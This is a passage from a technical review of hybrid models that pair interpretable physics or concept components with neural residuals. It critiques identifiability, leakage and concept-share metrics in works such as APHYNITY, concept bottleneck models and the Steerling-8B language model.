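Yin and colleagues set α to 0.2 and give the period as 6 in one place and 12 in another. With a period of 6, the smallest correction makes gravity 3.5 percent too weak and the period 1.8 percent too long, even with perfect data. With a period of 12, it makes the period 7 percent too long. Their pendulums started in various positions, so the comparison is rough, but much of the reported 4 percent error could come from the rule rather than training.

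The rule fails completely under heavy friction. Yin and colleagues discuss a pendulum with the angle e^(−t) cos t, which corresponds to ω² = 2 and α = 2 in the small-swing version of the equation. Along this trajectory, the correction is e^(−t)(a cos t + 2 sin t), and its mean square is smallest at a = −2/3. Since a cannot be negative, the rule would give the weakest gravity allowed. The total squared correction is 3 with the true gravity and 0.5 with none. Yin and colleagues state instead that the smallest correction gives the true value, a = 2, which would be right if angle and speed were uncorrelated over the observed states.

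The falling ball is a bad case for a different reason. Drag on it always points upwards, so it doesn't average out. Choosing g to make the correction to the acceleration as small as possible over the first second gives g ≈ 5.5 instead of 10.

Reaction–diffusion has no identity like the one for the pendulum. One of the missing reaction terms is the concentration u, which is always negatively correlated with its own diffusion term because diffusion lowers peaks and fills troughs. Other terms may offset this correlation, but the rule does not guarantee the 2.3 percent error.

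### A black box that cannot hide bad physics

Kuang and Lin (2024), in *Structural Constraints for Physics-augmented Learning*, object to unlimited black boxes for another reason. If the physics is wrong, a powerful network will compensate for the error, and the accurate predictions of the sum will make the physics look better than it is. They want a black box that cannot compensate in this way. They add it to the output of the physical model rather than to the equation of motion, so the physical model remains usable by itself.

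They propose two conditions, which have to hold for every setting of the parameters on both sides:

- Zeroth-order incompatibility: the black box's output is orthogonal to the physical model's output. If the physics is correct, every best-fitting combination then has a black-box part of zero.
- First-order incompatibility: the black box's output is orthogonal to the derivative of the physical model's output with respect to its parameters. The best-fitting combination then has the same physical parameters as the physical model fitted alone.

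The first-order condition resembles Plumlee's, but Kuang and Lin build it into the black box instead of into a prior. The condition lets an analyst fit the physical model once and then fit the black box to the residuals, without alternating between the two.

Kuang and Lin's example is a pendulum driven by a motor. The physical model is the linear approximation for small swings, with an unknown damping ratio. If the motor's torque is a sine wave, a linear model responds only at the wave's frequency. They therefore build the black box from Chebyshev polynomials of odd degree, which turn a wave of the right amplitude into waves at 3, 5, 7 and higher odd multiples of its frequency. Over a long period, waves of different frequencies are orthogonal, so both conditions hold.

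They then trained and tested the black box on random torques. The mismatch below is the root mean square error on new data, as a percentage of the size of the true signal.

| Torque amplitude | Physical model alone | With the black box |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.45% | 6.25% |
| 10 | 88.76% | 81.83% |

At the medium amplitude, the black box halves the error, and refitting the damping ratio afterwards changes it by only 0.047 percent. At the large amplitude, the real pendulum swings over the top, which the linear model cannot describe. The black box barely helps there, and Kuang and Lin count this as a success because the combined model's failure reveals that the linear model's physics is wrong.

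The evidence for this reading is thin. The proof of orthogonality covers only sine waves of one amplitude, not the random torques used for training and testing. For torques spread evenly over the allowed range, the cubic Chebyshev polynomial and a straight line have an absolute cosine of about 0.5, whereas orthogonality requires 0. The failure at large amplitude may also have a simpler cause. The black box applies a fixed curve to the torque and then a linear filter, and such a model might be unable to describe a pendulum going over the top even without orthogonality. Training an unrestricted network on the same data would have helped separate the two explanations.

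The first-order condition also conflicts with the aim of APHYNITY. It gives the physical part the same parameters as fitting the physical model alone, and in Yin and colleagues' experiments those parameters had errors of up to 67.6 percent. Kuang and Lin's approach suits someone who wants to find out whether an equation is adequate, but measuring a constant in an equation already known to be incomplete requires a correction that can change the estimate.

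Uniqueness matters less to engineers who only need the sum of the two parts. Kon, de Vos and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Precision Motion of an Interventional X-ray System*, control a hospital X-ray machine with a physical model plus a neural network. The physical model covers mass, inertia, gravity and simple friction, and the network covers the pull of the cables and more complicated friction. The combination is unidentifiable, so they penalize whatever part of the network's output the physical model could have produced. The machine followed its intended path with a fifth of the error it had with the best physical model.

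That result does not show whether the estimated mass or inertia is accurate. Kon and colleagues note that the cable acts like an extra inertia that varies with the machine's position. The penalty favors fits in which the physical model accounts for the average of this effect, so the estimated inertia probably describes the machine and its cable together. This doesn't harm a controller, but it would mislead anyone who wanted the inertia of the machine alone.

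### When every system has its own parameters

All the methods so far estimate, or can estimate, a single set of physical parameters. A hybrid generative model handles many systems at once, such as a collection of pendulums that differ in length, friction and driving force. It assumes that each recording comes from hidden physical variables, which enter a known equation, and hidden abstract variables, which enter a neural network. Training has to fit both the network and a way to infer the two kinds of variable from a recording.

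Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models*, show that the neural part of such a model is not identifiable. If an abstract variable z follows a standard normal distribution, so does −z, and a network that uses −z wherever another uses z generates data with the same distribution. Many nonlinear relabelings also leave the distribution of z unchanged. Ye and colleagues argue that the physical variables do not have this problem, because the equation is fixed, but that the flexible network can outweigh them in practice.

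The analyst provides part of this protection by specifying the distribution of the physical variables in advance. If that distribution is centred on the wrong strength of gravity, a network that receives the angle φ can compensate for most of the error by adding the same multiple of sin φ for every pendulum.

Ye and colleagues address this by grouping the recordings by the system they come from. The model estimates the likely values of the abstract variables from a few recordings of one pendulum, then has to reproduce other recordings of that pendulum. They prove that this identifies the abstract variables up to a linear transformation, given enough different systems. The number required is de + 1, where d is the number of abstract variables and e is how many numbers describe the distribution of each. Their pendulum has three unknowns outside the physical equation (the friction, and the strength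 and frequency of the driving force), and a normal distribution is described by two numbers, so the requirement is 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. In their experiment, the correlation between the inferred and true variables passed 0.85 with seven systems and levelled off at eight.

The next table compares their model with an earlier hybrid and with a version of APHYNITY that they extended to infer separate parameters for each recording.

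| Forced, damped pendulum | APHYNITY | Earlier hybrid | With grouped recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the physical parameter | 0.070 | 0.041 | 0.016 |
| Correlation for the abstract variables | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Error in reproducing a recording | 0.052 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| Error in predicting from a new start | 2.37 | 1.74 | 0.069 |

The earlier hybrid reproduced the recordings it had seen slightly better than the new model did. But when Ye and colleagues started the same pendulum from a different position, the earlier hybrid's error was 25 times as large. They use such predictions as a substitute test when the true parameters are unknown, as with their videos of a real double pendulum. On those videos, the two older methods did 100 to 1,000 times worse on new predictions than on reproduction, while the new model did about equally well on both.

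Grouping the recordings helps the physical parameters less than the abstract ones. In a simulated double pendulum, the squared error of the physical parameters fell only from 0.397 to 0.385. The method also depends on knowing which recordings belong together. For the videos, Ye and colleagues grouped each clip with the seven samples just before it, and they concede that the method does not apply without such information.

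## How do concept-based networks and language models handle what their concepts miss?

So far, the interpretable part has used inputs that already mean something, such as age or dose. Images and text offer no such inputs, since the coefficient of a single pixel explains nothing. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, therefore compute interpretable inputs first. For a knee X-ray, one network estimates concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A second model, often linear, then predicts arthritis severity from these estimates alone. If the network misses a bone spur, a radiologist can correct that concept and get a new prediction.

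### What an incomplete list costs

A bottleneck can't use anything that its concepts leave out. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) uses CIFAR-100, a set of images of objects from 100 classes in 20 groups of five. If the group is the only concept, a model that always identifies it correctly must still guess among five equally common classes, so its accuracy can't exceed 20 percent. The paper's bottleneck model reached 11 percent because it also misidentified some groups.

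The usual remedy is a residual channel, a set of extra units that the network computes from the image and passes to the final model alongside the concepts. Adding one raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 60 percent. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect on photographs of 50 animal species, first with all 85 concepts in the data set and then with only 9.

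| Model | Accuracy, 85 concepts | Accuracy, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Bottleneck | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Bottleneck with residual channel | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 100% | 76.2% |

With 9 concepts, the model with a residual channel beats even a classifier that knows the true concepts, so it must use information that the concepts lack. (Each species has a fixed list of concepts, and a linear classifier can tell any two different lists apart, so a more flexible classifier would not help.)

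### Bypassing the concepts

The network computes the concepts and the residual from the same image, so the residual can contain everything the concepts contain, as well as the answer. This is the overlap described in earlier sections. If a class's score is a linear function of the concepts plus any function of the image, the second term can represent every function the first can. Then c = 1, and the split is as arbitrary as it was for h = 2x.

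Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe an extreme case in which one residual unit encodes the class and the final linear layer gives every concept a weight of zero. We can read all the weights, but they show only that the prediction depends on an unnamed unit. Debot and Marra therefore distinguish "functional interpretability", which requires a readable final step, from "representation interpretability", which requires that step to use only readable quantities.

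Even a readable residual can have this problem. In one model, a network produces a logical rule for each image and applies it to the concepts. The rule could be "bone spurs and a narrow joint", but it could also be "always yes", in which case the network's choice of rule determines the answer whatever the concepts are.

### When the interpretable inputs can change

Training can also change learned inputs, which is a problem that regression doesn't have. A concept score is the output of a network, so it can shift during training, while a patient's recorded age stays the same whatever we do to the model.

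Suppose a score for bone spurs runs from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as "yes". Among patients with spurs, half will stay in hospital for 1 day and half for 4 days, for reasons visible elsewhere in the X-ray. If training rewards accurate predictions of the stay, the network can give the first group a score of 0.6 and the second a score of 0.9. The final model predicts 10 × (score − 0.5) days, which is right for both groups. Both scores are above 0.5, so the concept still looks perfectly accurate. But the score also carries information about the stay that is unrelated to spurs, and the coefficient of 10 attributes its effect to spurs. If a doctor confirms the finding by setting the score to 1, the prediction becomes 5 days, longer than any of these patients stayed.

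Researchers call this leakage. Debot and Marra prevent most of it by rounding each score to yes or no and by not using errors in the final prediction to adjust the concept detector. Another option is to train the final model on the true concepts. Marcou and colleagues cite a 2026 argument that some leakage is benign because it preserves useful information and corrections still work. The leakage in the example above is harmful because a correction makes the prediction worse.

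A concept can also have the wrong meaning from the start. To save labour, many researchers let vision-language models label the concepts. Barbiero and colleagues tested three such models on pictures of digits with increasing amounts of red. All three often ranked the pictures wrongly, and two could change their answer when two pictures swapped places. Using one model's image encoder to compare each picture with a ready-made series of red ones gave a perfect ranking without retraining.

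### Decorrelating the concepts and the residual

Zabounidis and colleagues studied leakage in the other direction, from the concepts into the residual. They compared three ways of preventing it:

- a penalty on the covariance between concepts and residual units
- whitening, which transforms all the units so that they become uncorrelated
- a penalty on an estimate of mutual information, which is zero only if the concepts and the residual are independent

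To see which part a model relied on, they replaced its predicted concepts first with the true ones and then with those of another image chosen at random. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of 200 bird species. The concepts are complete for the birds.

| Model | Objects, normal | True concepts | Random concepts | Birds, normal | True concepts | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
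| No residual | 11% | 20% | 1% | 75% | 99% | 2% |
| Untreated residual | 60% | 72% | 59% | 79% | 93% | 75% |
| Covariance penalty | 60% | 73% | 59% | 79% | 94% | 61% |
| Whitening | 60% | 68% | 59% | 79% | 96% | 60% |
| Mutual-information penalty | 60% | 83% | 8% | 76% | 96% | 19% |

With an untreated residual, giving the model the wrong group of objects lowered its accuracy by only one point, but giving it the true group raised its accuracy by 12 points. So a model that responds well to corrections may still be able to make almost all of its predictions without the concepts.

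On the objects, the covariance penalty and whitening made no difference to the test with random concepts. Neither prevents the residual from identifying the class by itself, as an example with two residual units shows. Suppose the 100 classes are spaced evenly around a circle, with the five classes of each group 72 degrees apart, and the two units give an image's position on the circle, which identifies its class exactly. Five evenly spaced points average to the centre, so the average position is the same for every group, and the residual is uncorrelated with every concept. A linear final layer can identify the class by comparing the position with each class's direction, without using the concepts. The split of each class's score is then orthogonal and unique, but the interpretable part is zero.

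(The covariance penalty, as printed, also skips the entries that pair the first concept with the first residual unit, the second with the second, and so on. If the code does the same, a residual unit can copy its own concept at no cost.)

The mutual-information penalty rules out the circle. With the penalty, accuracy on the objects fell to 8 percent when the group was random, close to the 4 or 5 percent we would expect if the group came only from the concept. When the residual was random instead, accuracy was 11 percent, the same as for the model without a residual. On these data, the split was close to the one we would want, in which the concept determines the group and the residual determines the class within it.

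The penalty did not lower accuracy on the objects, but accuracy fell by three points on the birds and five on a set of knee X-rays. On another version of the bird data, with noisier labels, the penalty also lowered accuracy by three points and made the model depend on concepts it would have done better without.

### Measuring how much the residual matters

A residual that is independent of the concepts can still determine every prediction. Debot and Marra therefore measure how much a model uses its residual channel, whatever the channel contains. They run the model once normally and once with the residual set to a value that does not depend on the image, such as the residual's average. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of cases in which both runs give the same prediction, so a higher score means less reliance on the residual.

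This is one minus the decision disagreement rate from the credit-risk model *findr*, so it too can look good simply because one outcome is rare. The score also needs a fairly large test set. With 1,000 cases, the inequality that Debot and Marra use guarantees only that the true score is within 4.3 percentage points of the measured one, with 95 percent confidence. (They give 2 points.)

They also turn the idea into a penalty, β times the difference between the outputs of the two runs. For an additive predictor, we can work out exactly what such a penalty does. Let f be a linear function of the concepts, with a constant, let g be any function of the image, and let h be the best possible predictor. Replacing g by its average changes the output by g minus that average, so if we measure the difference by its mean square, the penalty is β Var(g). The best fit is then

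f = Ph, g = (h − Ph)/(1 + β),

where Ph is the projection of h onto the linear functions of the concepts. Any positive β gives the same interpretable part, the one that orthogonalization would also give. The strength of the penalty determines only how much of the remainder the model keeps. At β = 1 it keeps half, and the mean squared error rises by a quarter of the remainder's variance. Debot and Marra's models classify images and are mostly not additive, so the formula is only a guide to their behavior.

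They tested five kinds of model on photographs of celebrities, with facial attributes as concepts, and on pairs of handwritten digits to be added. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the residual, even for the digits, where the concepts fully determine the sum and some of the models were flexible enough to compute it. With the penalty, these flexible models became accurate while hardly using the residual.

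On the photographs, the accuracy of a model with a linear final layer fell only from 84.94 to 84.75 percent. The penalty shifted many of the largest weights for predicting "young" from unnamed residual units to concepts such as gray hair.

On the digits, a linear final layer was accurate only when it depended on the residual. Debot and Marra explain this with the example of an outcome that occurs when exactly one of two concepts is present. No linear function of the two concepts can represent that outcome, but the residual can supply the missing combinations. A model may therefore need its residual either because the concepts leave something out or because the final layer is too simple to combine them. Adding more concepts helps only in the first case.

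Randomly switching off the residual during training raised the score only as far as it could without lowering accuracy. A version that trained the concept part on its own error helped only slightly.

### Letting the residual respond to a correction

In most models with a residual channel, correcting a concept leaves the residual as it was. If the network has missed a bone spur, its residual may contain the same mistake in another form, and this can work against the correction. Marcou and colleagues therefore model the concepts and the residual units together. For each image, their network estimates an average for every score, on the log-odds scale, and a matrix Σ of variances and covariances, and it treats the scores as jointly normal. When someone sets all the concept scores to corrected values z, the expected residual changes from μ_r to

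μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

where μ_c contains the original concept averages, Σ_cc their covariances, and Σ_rc the covariances between residual and concepts. Suppose there is one concept, with an average of −1 and a variance of 1, and its covariance with a residual unit is 0.5. Correcting the concept to 3 raises that unit by 0.5 × 4 = 2.

The factor Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ contains the slopes from a regression of the residual on the concepts, so this step resembles the difference between the two coefficients in the earlier example, where Y = X + Z plus noise and X and Z have a correlation of 0.8. If X is a concept and Z the residual, raising X by 1 raises the prediction by 1 when Z is fixed, and by 1.8 when Z changes with X as it usually does. A doctor who corrects a mistake provides evidence about the patient, so the network should revise its other estimates too, including the residual. This argument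 doesn't apply when someone asks what would happen if a surgeon removed the spur.

Marcou and colleagues also add a training objective that penalizes wrong predictions made with the true concepts and the updated residual. On the bird photographs with only 22 of 112 concepts, their model was 68.2 percent accurate, compared with 49.0 percent for a similar model without a residual. Correcting all 22 concepts raised their model's accuracy above 90 percent. A linear classifier that received the true concepts reached 84.9 percent, so the residual still improved predictions after the correction.

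In a stress test with 500 residual units instead of 20, correcting the concepts hardly changed the accuracy when the model was trained without the extra objective, even though the residual still updated. With the objective, the model responded to corrections about as well as it had with 20 units. So updating the residual isn't enough on its own, and the training objective probably accounts for much of the improvement.

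The update uses only the covariance that the network estimates for a given image. If the concept and residual vary together across images but their estimated errors are unrelated, correcting the concept doesn't change the residual. Marcou and colleagues name this as a limitation. They also leave what the individual residual units represent to future work.

### Isolation and consistency

Barbiero and colleagues protect the concept part from the residual during training. Let F(c) be the interpretable model's output for concepts c, let r(x) be the residual's contribution for input x, and let L be the prediction error. They train the two parts on different errors:

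- interpretable part: L(F(c), y)
- residual: L(sg[F(c)] + r(x), y)

The symbol sg stands for "stop-gradient", which means that the residual's training uses the value of F(c) but can't adjust the interpretable part to reduce the combined error. This achieves isolation, the property from the discussion of fitting order. For h = 2x, the interpretable slope goes to 2 whatever the starting values, and the residual has nothing left to fit. In the example with X and Z, the slope for X is 1.8, as it is whenever we fit the interpretable part first.

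A second property, consistency, requires that correcting the concepts from c to c′ change the complete prediction by exactly F(c′) − F(c), so the residual's contribution must stay fixed.

This approach can agree with that of Marcou and colleagues, even though the two look like opposites. In the example, an isolated model has a slope of 1.8 and a residual of Z − 0.8X, so correcting X by 1 with the residual fixed changes the prediction by 1.8. A jointly fitted model has a slope of 1, and updating Z adds the other 0.8 if the errors in the estimates of X and Z are related in the same way as X and Z themselves. The isolated residual doesn't need an update here because it is already uncorrelated with the concept.

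### Does good design remove the trade-off?

Barbiero and colleagues use small language models to test their claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design. They trained all the models on simple stories, with a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The interpretable models used 623 concepts and a linear map from concepts to the next token. They measured error by perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty as the model's predictions have on average.

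The plain bottleneck had a perplexity more than ten times that of an ordinary language model. A residual closed most of the gap, and the model with isolation and consistency did best among the interpretable ones. The abstract says that such models "match" ordinary ones, but the results section says only that they come within a small factor. (The best of them also has about 40 percent more parameters than the ordinary model.)

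Switching off the residual returned perplexity to roughly the level of the plain bottleneck. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability that a model gives to the correct token, so the residual makes the correct token several times more likely on average, perhaps ten times. The concepts explain none of that improvement. This agrees with Barbiero and colleagues' theory, in which the residual supplies the information about the outcome that the interpretable prediction lacks. The amount of missing information is zero only if the interpretable model already uses everything relevant in the input. Their design allows an accurate model to contain an undamaged interpretable part, but does not make that part accurate.

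The design does improve control. With an unconstrained residual, changing a concept had only about a third of the effect on the next token that it had in the plain bottleneck. Adding isolation and consistency made the effect about twice as large as with the unconstrained residual, and it was the same with the residual on or off. The design therefore gives much more control over a model through its concepts without giving up accuracy, but it doesn't remove the trade-off between accuracy and a complete explanation.

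In this experiment, isolation protects the map from concepts to tokens, but the residual can still affect how the model recognizes concepts, because the concept detector and the residual share a network that trains on everything at once. This model recognized concepts slightly better than the plain bottleneck did.

### Steerling-8B

The largest test so far comes from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. It writes by filling in masked tokens, a block at a time. For each token, the model computes a hidden state h, a list of roughly 4,000 numbers, and splits it into three parts:

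h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 named "known" concepts, and u is a weighted sum of directions for about 101,000 unnamed "discovered" concepts. The residual ε is the rest of h. The score of each possible output token is a linear function of h, so it is also the sum of contributions from k, u and ε.

An automatic system labelled the training text with the known concepts. People rated how well concept names fitted the words typical of each concept. The system's names scored 3.98 out of 5, and names written by humans scored 3.50.

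Even with its concept module, Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent, on average, of the benchmark scores of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In a series of smaller models, concept recognition and the other interpretability measures improved with scale, and Madsen and colleagues found no sign that the loss in accuracy grew. The smallest models make this trend look stronger than it is, because the concept module took up 89 percent of their parameters, compared with 4 percent in Steerling-8B.

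Madsen and colleagues call the attribution to the three parts exact, and as arithmetic it is. But they define ε as h − k − u, so the sum is always h, and the predictions are the same whatever k and u are. This is the ambiguity of f + g once more. The training procedure has to fix the split, and it uses several devices:

- The weights of the known concepts have to match the labels.
- The discovered part has to reproduce what the known concepts leave over.
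- A penalty reduces the covariance between the known and discovered parts.
- Training randomly drops parts of the residual, so the model can't rely on it completely.

Like the penalty that Zabounidis and colleagues tested, the covariance penalty detects only linear dependence between the two parts. The contributions of individual discovered concepts are even less certain. To save parameters, Madsen and colleagues confine all 101,000 directions to a 256-dimensional space, so many different combinations of concepts add up to the same u. Labels help to choose a combination for the known concepts, but the discovered concepts have no labels.

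### Why a full concept share proves little

Madsen and colleagues measure the concept share of a prediction as

(|known| + |discovered|) / (|known| + |discovered| + |residual|),

using the contributions to a token's score. Steerling-8B has an average share of 0.876. This doesn't mean that named concepts explain 88 percent of its predictions, because the numerator includes the discovered concepts. The absolute values can mislead too. If the known concepts contribute 10, the discovered ones −9 and the residual 1, the share is 95 percent, although the residual supplies half of the total score of 2.

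Leaving out the residual is an easy way to raise the concepts' share to 100 percent. Madsen and colleagues tried this with a model of about 1 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible of four endings to a passage, accuracy was about 0.36 with the residual and 0.31 without it. Guessing gives 0.25, so leaving out the residual removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing, and they decided to keep it.

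The smaller model's perfect share doesn't measure the quality of its split, since any model without a residual gets the same result. If we renamed another model's residual "discovered concept 101,197", that model's share would rise to 100 percent, but we would understand it no better. When a network has to send everything through its concept units, those units may carry the information that a residual would have carried, as the bone-spur score did with the length of stay.

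The concept share can rise while the split gets worse, as happened in the main training run of Steerling-8B. The share rose from 0.62 to 0.85 over the run, but the covariance between the known and discovered parts increased sharply in the final third. Madsen and colleagues attribute this increase to two changes in the training schedule. The model had to fill in more masked tokens at once, and it saw the true concepts less often, so the two parts came to carry overlapping information. The validation loss stayed roughly level from the middle of the run onward, so it did not reveal the problem.

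They also tested whether the concepts could be used to steer the model late in this run. Adding a concept's direction to the hidden states brought out the concept more strongly than asking for it in the prompt (average scores of 1.07 and 0.91 out of 2), but the text was of much lower quality (0.97 compared with 1.59). About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered toward them. The model's training had not included changes to its hidden states like these, so the researchers added a phase of training with steering to the next stage.
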